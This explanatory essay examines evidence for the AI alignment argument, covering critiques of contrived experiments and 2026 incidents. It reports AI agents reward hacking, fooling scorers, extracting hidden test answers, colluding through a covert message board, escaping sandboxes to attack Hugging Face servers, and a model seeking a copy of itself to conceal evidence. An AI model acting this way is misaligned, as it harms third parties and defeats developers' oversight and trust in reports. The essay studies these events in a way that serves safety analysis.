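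Summerfield and colleagues also object to contrived settings. In one experiment a model blackmailed an employee who was having an affair, but the researchers had written the story to rule out other ways of reaching the model's goal. Other experiments gave models conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless subject. A model that was told to recommend one dessert and then learned that another was better might waver in the same way without anyone calling it a threat to humanity.

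One reply is that a single example can still be useful if researchers claim only that a behaviour is possible. A study in which a model hid its insider trading makes this point about its own result. A developer who wants to prevent rare but disastrous behaviour also has good reason to create situations that make it more likely, much as a car maker crashes cars on purpose. Summerfield and colleagues could answer that crash tests tell us little about how often cars crash, and that readers regularly mistake such tests for evidence of frequency.

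A stronger defence of the alignment argument is that the criticism mostly concerns scheming. Summerfield and colleagues accept that there is a large literature on reward hacking and related problems, including in language models. They also accept one of its more striking results, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. They object only to that study's decision to count unexpected moves as hacking, since these may just have been bad moves.

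Some experiments on reward hacking withstand these complaints better than others. Pan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues compared agents under controlled conditions and measured both rewards, and their conclusions don't depend on what an agent wanted or believed. Their settings were artificial, but they didn't use a dramatic story to elicit the behaviour.

*ImpossibleBench* is more open to objection. Its tasks can't be passed honestly, so GPT-5's cheating rate of 54% is weak evidence of how often it cheats in ordinary work. The tests also contradict the task description, so a model may be confused about which to follow. The prompts that discouraged cheating make confusion a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out.

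In Anthropic's experiments on the spread of bad behaviour, the model may have been role-playing after it learned to cheat, by producing the kind of text that people write about villainous machines. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model that cheating is allowed, provides the kind of control condition that the critics wanted. The model cheated with or without this permission, but it misbehaved more widely only without it. This fits the idea that the model was learning what kind of character to play. Even so, a model that plays a saboteur can do real damage if it has access to a company's code.

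*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state how many independent runs the researchers carried out, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would also have to train models of several sizes in the same way and give them the same opportunities to cheat. With frontier models, only the companies that build them can do this.

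## Behaviour of frontier systems in 2026 and how researchers read it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models twice tried to get passing scores in ways their developers did not want. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in one evaluation that METR could not measure its ability reliably. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while taking a cybersecurity test. Unlike many laboratory experiments, neither test was meant to provoke cheating. Both cases support the first half of the alignment argument, but only the attack on Hugging Face did much harm. Researchers disagree about whether to blame the models or the way OpenAI ran the test.

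### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

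The result depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, but the gap between the first and last rows is a rough measure of misspecification. The intended goal was to solve the tasks within the rules, and the proxy was a passing score. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was at least 24 times as long when judged by the proxy as when judged by the intended goal. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks. This fits earlier benchmark results suggesting that models cheat most on tasks at the limit of their ability.

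It is harder to tell whether greater capability widened the gap. Transformer notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by METR's usual rule, yet had the highest cheating rate of any public model. Models of similar measured ability can apparently differ a lot in how often they cheat, perhaps because their developers trained them differently. The comparison is rough because METR's rule counts a task as failed when the model cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. METR also warns that prompts and task wording can affect the cheating rate.

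The cheating did no damage apart from spoiling the measurement, and METR found it partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported other misbehaviour by the model, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasons that if developers can catch this, they would probably catch something worse. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour. For this evaluation, OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

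### The attack on Hugging Face

The July test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked in the specified way.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code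 on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI discovered suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flags, and the agents had worked out how to produce the correct ones within hours of making contact, so they could have passed by submitting them. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

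Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand or gain access to the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. This difference matters little for the alignment argument, because either way the agents were trying to pass without doing the task. The figures are approximate, since the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

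### Goal, proxy and capability

OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could exploit particular flaws, and used the flag as a proxy for this ability. The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so most of them had not simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, calling it social engineering. But these reservations rarely stopped an agent, and over 90% of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack.

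In other respects the attack fits the alignment argument less neatly. A system that perfectly optimised the actual proxy would have submitted the flag and stopped, but these agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. OpenAI was also testing the agents rather than training them, so the attack reflected tendencies they had already acquired, which makes it partly an inner alignment problem.

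OpenAI's account of the earlier training is better evidence for the argument than the attack, because in training the model learned from the objective itself to do something its designers did not want. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to make a social-media post show a particular time, although the page it was using had no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI later found in its records that agents had probed their environment in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model.

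OpenAI also reports that reward hacks have become more complex as its models have become more capable. In ExploitGym, agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Harder optimisation could explain this, but agents that work for longer also have more time to come across the board. More complex hacks are not necessarily more frequent, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of those it has seen. There is stronger evidence that capability makes reward hacking more dangerous, since the boat in *CoastRunners* also exploited its objective but could only go round in circles.

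Misspecification doesn't easily explain why agents helped one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to situations where they were supposed to work alone. If so, this is goal misgeneralisation, although OpenAI found that training had also occasionally rewarded unauthorised cooperation.

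The incident provides mixed evidence for the instrumental-incentives argument. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials, in line with Russell's prediction that capable systems would seek resources. But some agents agreed to end their own runs early to benefit the others, which is not self-preserving behaviour. The agents often discussed deceiving the automated scorer and evading security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people, and no agent that had tried to alert anyone. In 2022 Gates could not point to any comparable behaviour in existing systems. The attack is now a real example of agents acquiring resources that nobody had given them, but it does not show agents resisting shutdown.

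### Other explanations

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The tasks clearly mattered, and the attack might not have happened if all of them had been solvable. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task the models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved.

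But people will sometimes give AI systems impossible tasks without realising it, and will want the systems to tell them so. OpenAI admits that it struggles to ensure every training task can be solved as intended. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Attacks as large as July's may be rare, but the underlying behaviour has appeared in more than one test and at more than one company.

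Others blame poor containment. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these evaluations, and an internal team had noticed agents communicating and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Küsters, in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, calls the attack a textbook example of reward hacking but argues that the danger comes from how much freedom people give a model to act, not from the model itself. LeCun also blamed the sandboxes.

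OpenAI has some evidence for this explanation. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. If the original rate were 10%, a hundredfold reduction would still leave the models compromising infrastructure in one run in a thousand. Weak containment also wouldn't explain why the agents tried to get out. People who blame containment, like interviewees who expected developers to test systems before release, are disputing the danger. They can still accept that systems miss their designers' intentions.

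The programmer Simon Willison suspected that the model was still in training and had not yet learned the safety behaviour that developers add later. This may be part of the explanation, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model. However, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, also took part, although OpenAI had switched off some of its cybersecurity safeguards for the test.

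The attack could also be an ordinary software failure, since it depended on flaws in several programs and much of OpenAI's response is ordinary engineering, such as stronger isolation and better monitoring. But faulty software doesn't usually look for another way to continue once the fault is fixed. In early July OpenAI's security team closed one route and accidentally erased an earlier message board. Within days the agents had set up a new board and regained access to the internet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI can solve the problem while treating it as practical engineering. It is too early to tell whether he is right, because OpenAI's new measures include training agents to stop when a task is impossible, which would address their behaviour as well as their surroundings.

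Outsiders have not been able to establish the root cause. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at a limited period. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which The Decoder lists among the questions that METR thinks such an inquiry should answer. The best evidence for the alignment argument therefore comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting the attack as exceptional, so its admission that training rewarded similar behaviour is more credible than its claim that the scenario was an outlier.

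### The July letter and the September paper

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. Fortune also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown.

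The letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* is mainly concerned with speed. It says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. One person might sign because faster progress would leave less time to correct misaligned systems, and another because it would leave less time to prepare for job losses.

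Amodei has also stressed misuse. Willison recounts that shortly before the letter appeared, Amodei set out Anthropic's position on models that anyone can download. He warned about authoritarian governments with powerful AI and about people using models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. These concerns are compatible with accepting the alignment argument, but his signature on a letter about speed does not show which concern matters most to him.

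The number of signatures also doesn't show how many of the signatories' colleagues agree, because worried people had a reason to sign and others could ignore the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it was not an act of rebellion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. Some signatories may still have worried about the consequences of being named, since a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 (24%) remained anonymous.

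In September, 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Pachocki and Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that the paper urges policymakers to look into how companies are building models that could improve themselves.

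AI Impacts asked about an intelligence explosion separately from Russell's argument. An explosion would make a mistaken objective more dangerous, because people would have less time to notice and correct it, but it would not make the mistake more likely. Someone who expects developers to specify objectives well could still fear an explosion, because it might give one company or government enormous power.

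The list of authors is also weak evidence of a change in opinion. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about the risks since 2023, and several of the others work in economics, philosophy or policy. Pachocki and Clark's participation is more informative, because they hold senior positions at companies that would bear much of the cost of tighter regulation. It shows that people at the top of the industry take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how common their opinion is among researchers.

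### Individual statements and held-back models

Some researchers were more explicit about losing control of AI. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* and reports that prominent AI pioneers backed the researcher's warning that humans could go extinct. Christiano's statement is among the public statements closest to the alignment argument, since a system that people can't control is dangerous mainly if it does something they don't want.

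The Jerusalem Post describes videos in which current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind explain their fears. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, complains that companies are racing one another "kind of blindfolded". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both companies, thinks AI companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate before any of them can slow down. Nanda's estimate could cover several causes of extinction, and the other two mainly criticise the race between companies.

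These speakers are an even less representative group than the people who signed the letter, because Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected the videos for a project to bring such worries to the public. The participants say their concerns are sincere and not marketing, and there is no particular reason to doubt this.

The Jerusalem Post also reports that on 28 September OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched. In August, Axios had reported that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. The August delay gives some support to interviewees who expected normal development to deal with safety problems. But neither decision is clear evidence about the alignment argument, because a company might hold back a model for exceeding its instructions, because people could misuse it, or because the public is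 watching closely after an embarrassing incident. A company's decision also doesn't show what its researchers believe.

### Researchers who drew different conclusions

People who knew the attack well differed in how alarming they found it. One of the investigators wrote on the website Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon seemed "spooked". LeCun, however, remained unconcerned.

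LeCun and the investigator could agree on nearly every fact about July and still disagree about the future. Companies can probably contain agents of this ability if they apply the safeguards they already have. People who expect those safeguards to improve as fast as the agents will see the attack as a harmful mistake that companies can learn from, while those who expect the agents to improve faster will see it as an early example of a problem that people may not be able to correct next time.

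We can't tell from public comments how many researchers hold each opinion, because sceptics who speak to journalists are self-selected too, and anyone who found the attack unremarkable had little reason to comment. In the small Cybernews poll after these events, more researchers chose misuse than misalignment as the greatest danger. A better test would be to resurvey the sceptics from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would change their estimates. Their earlier answers are on record, so a comparison could show whether the attack changed their minds.
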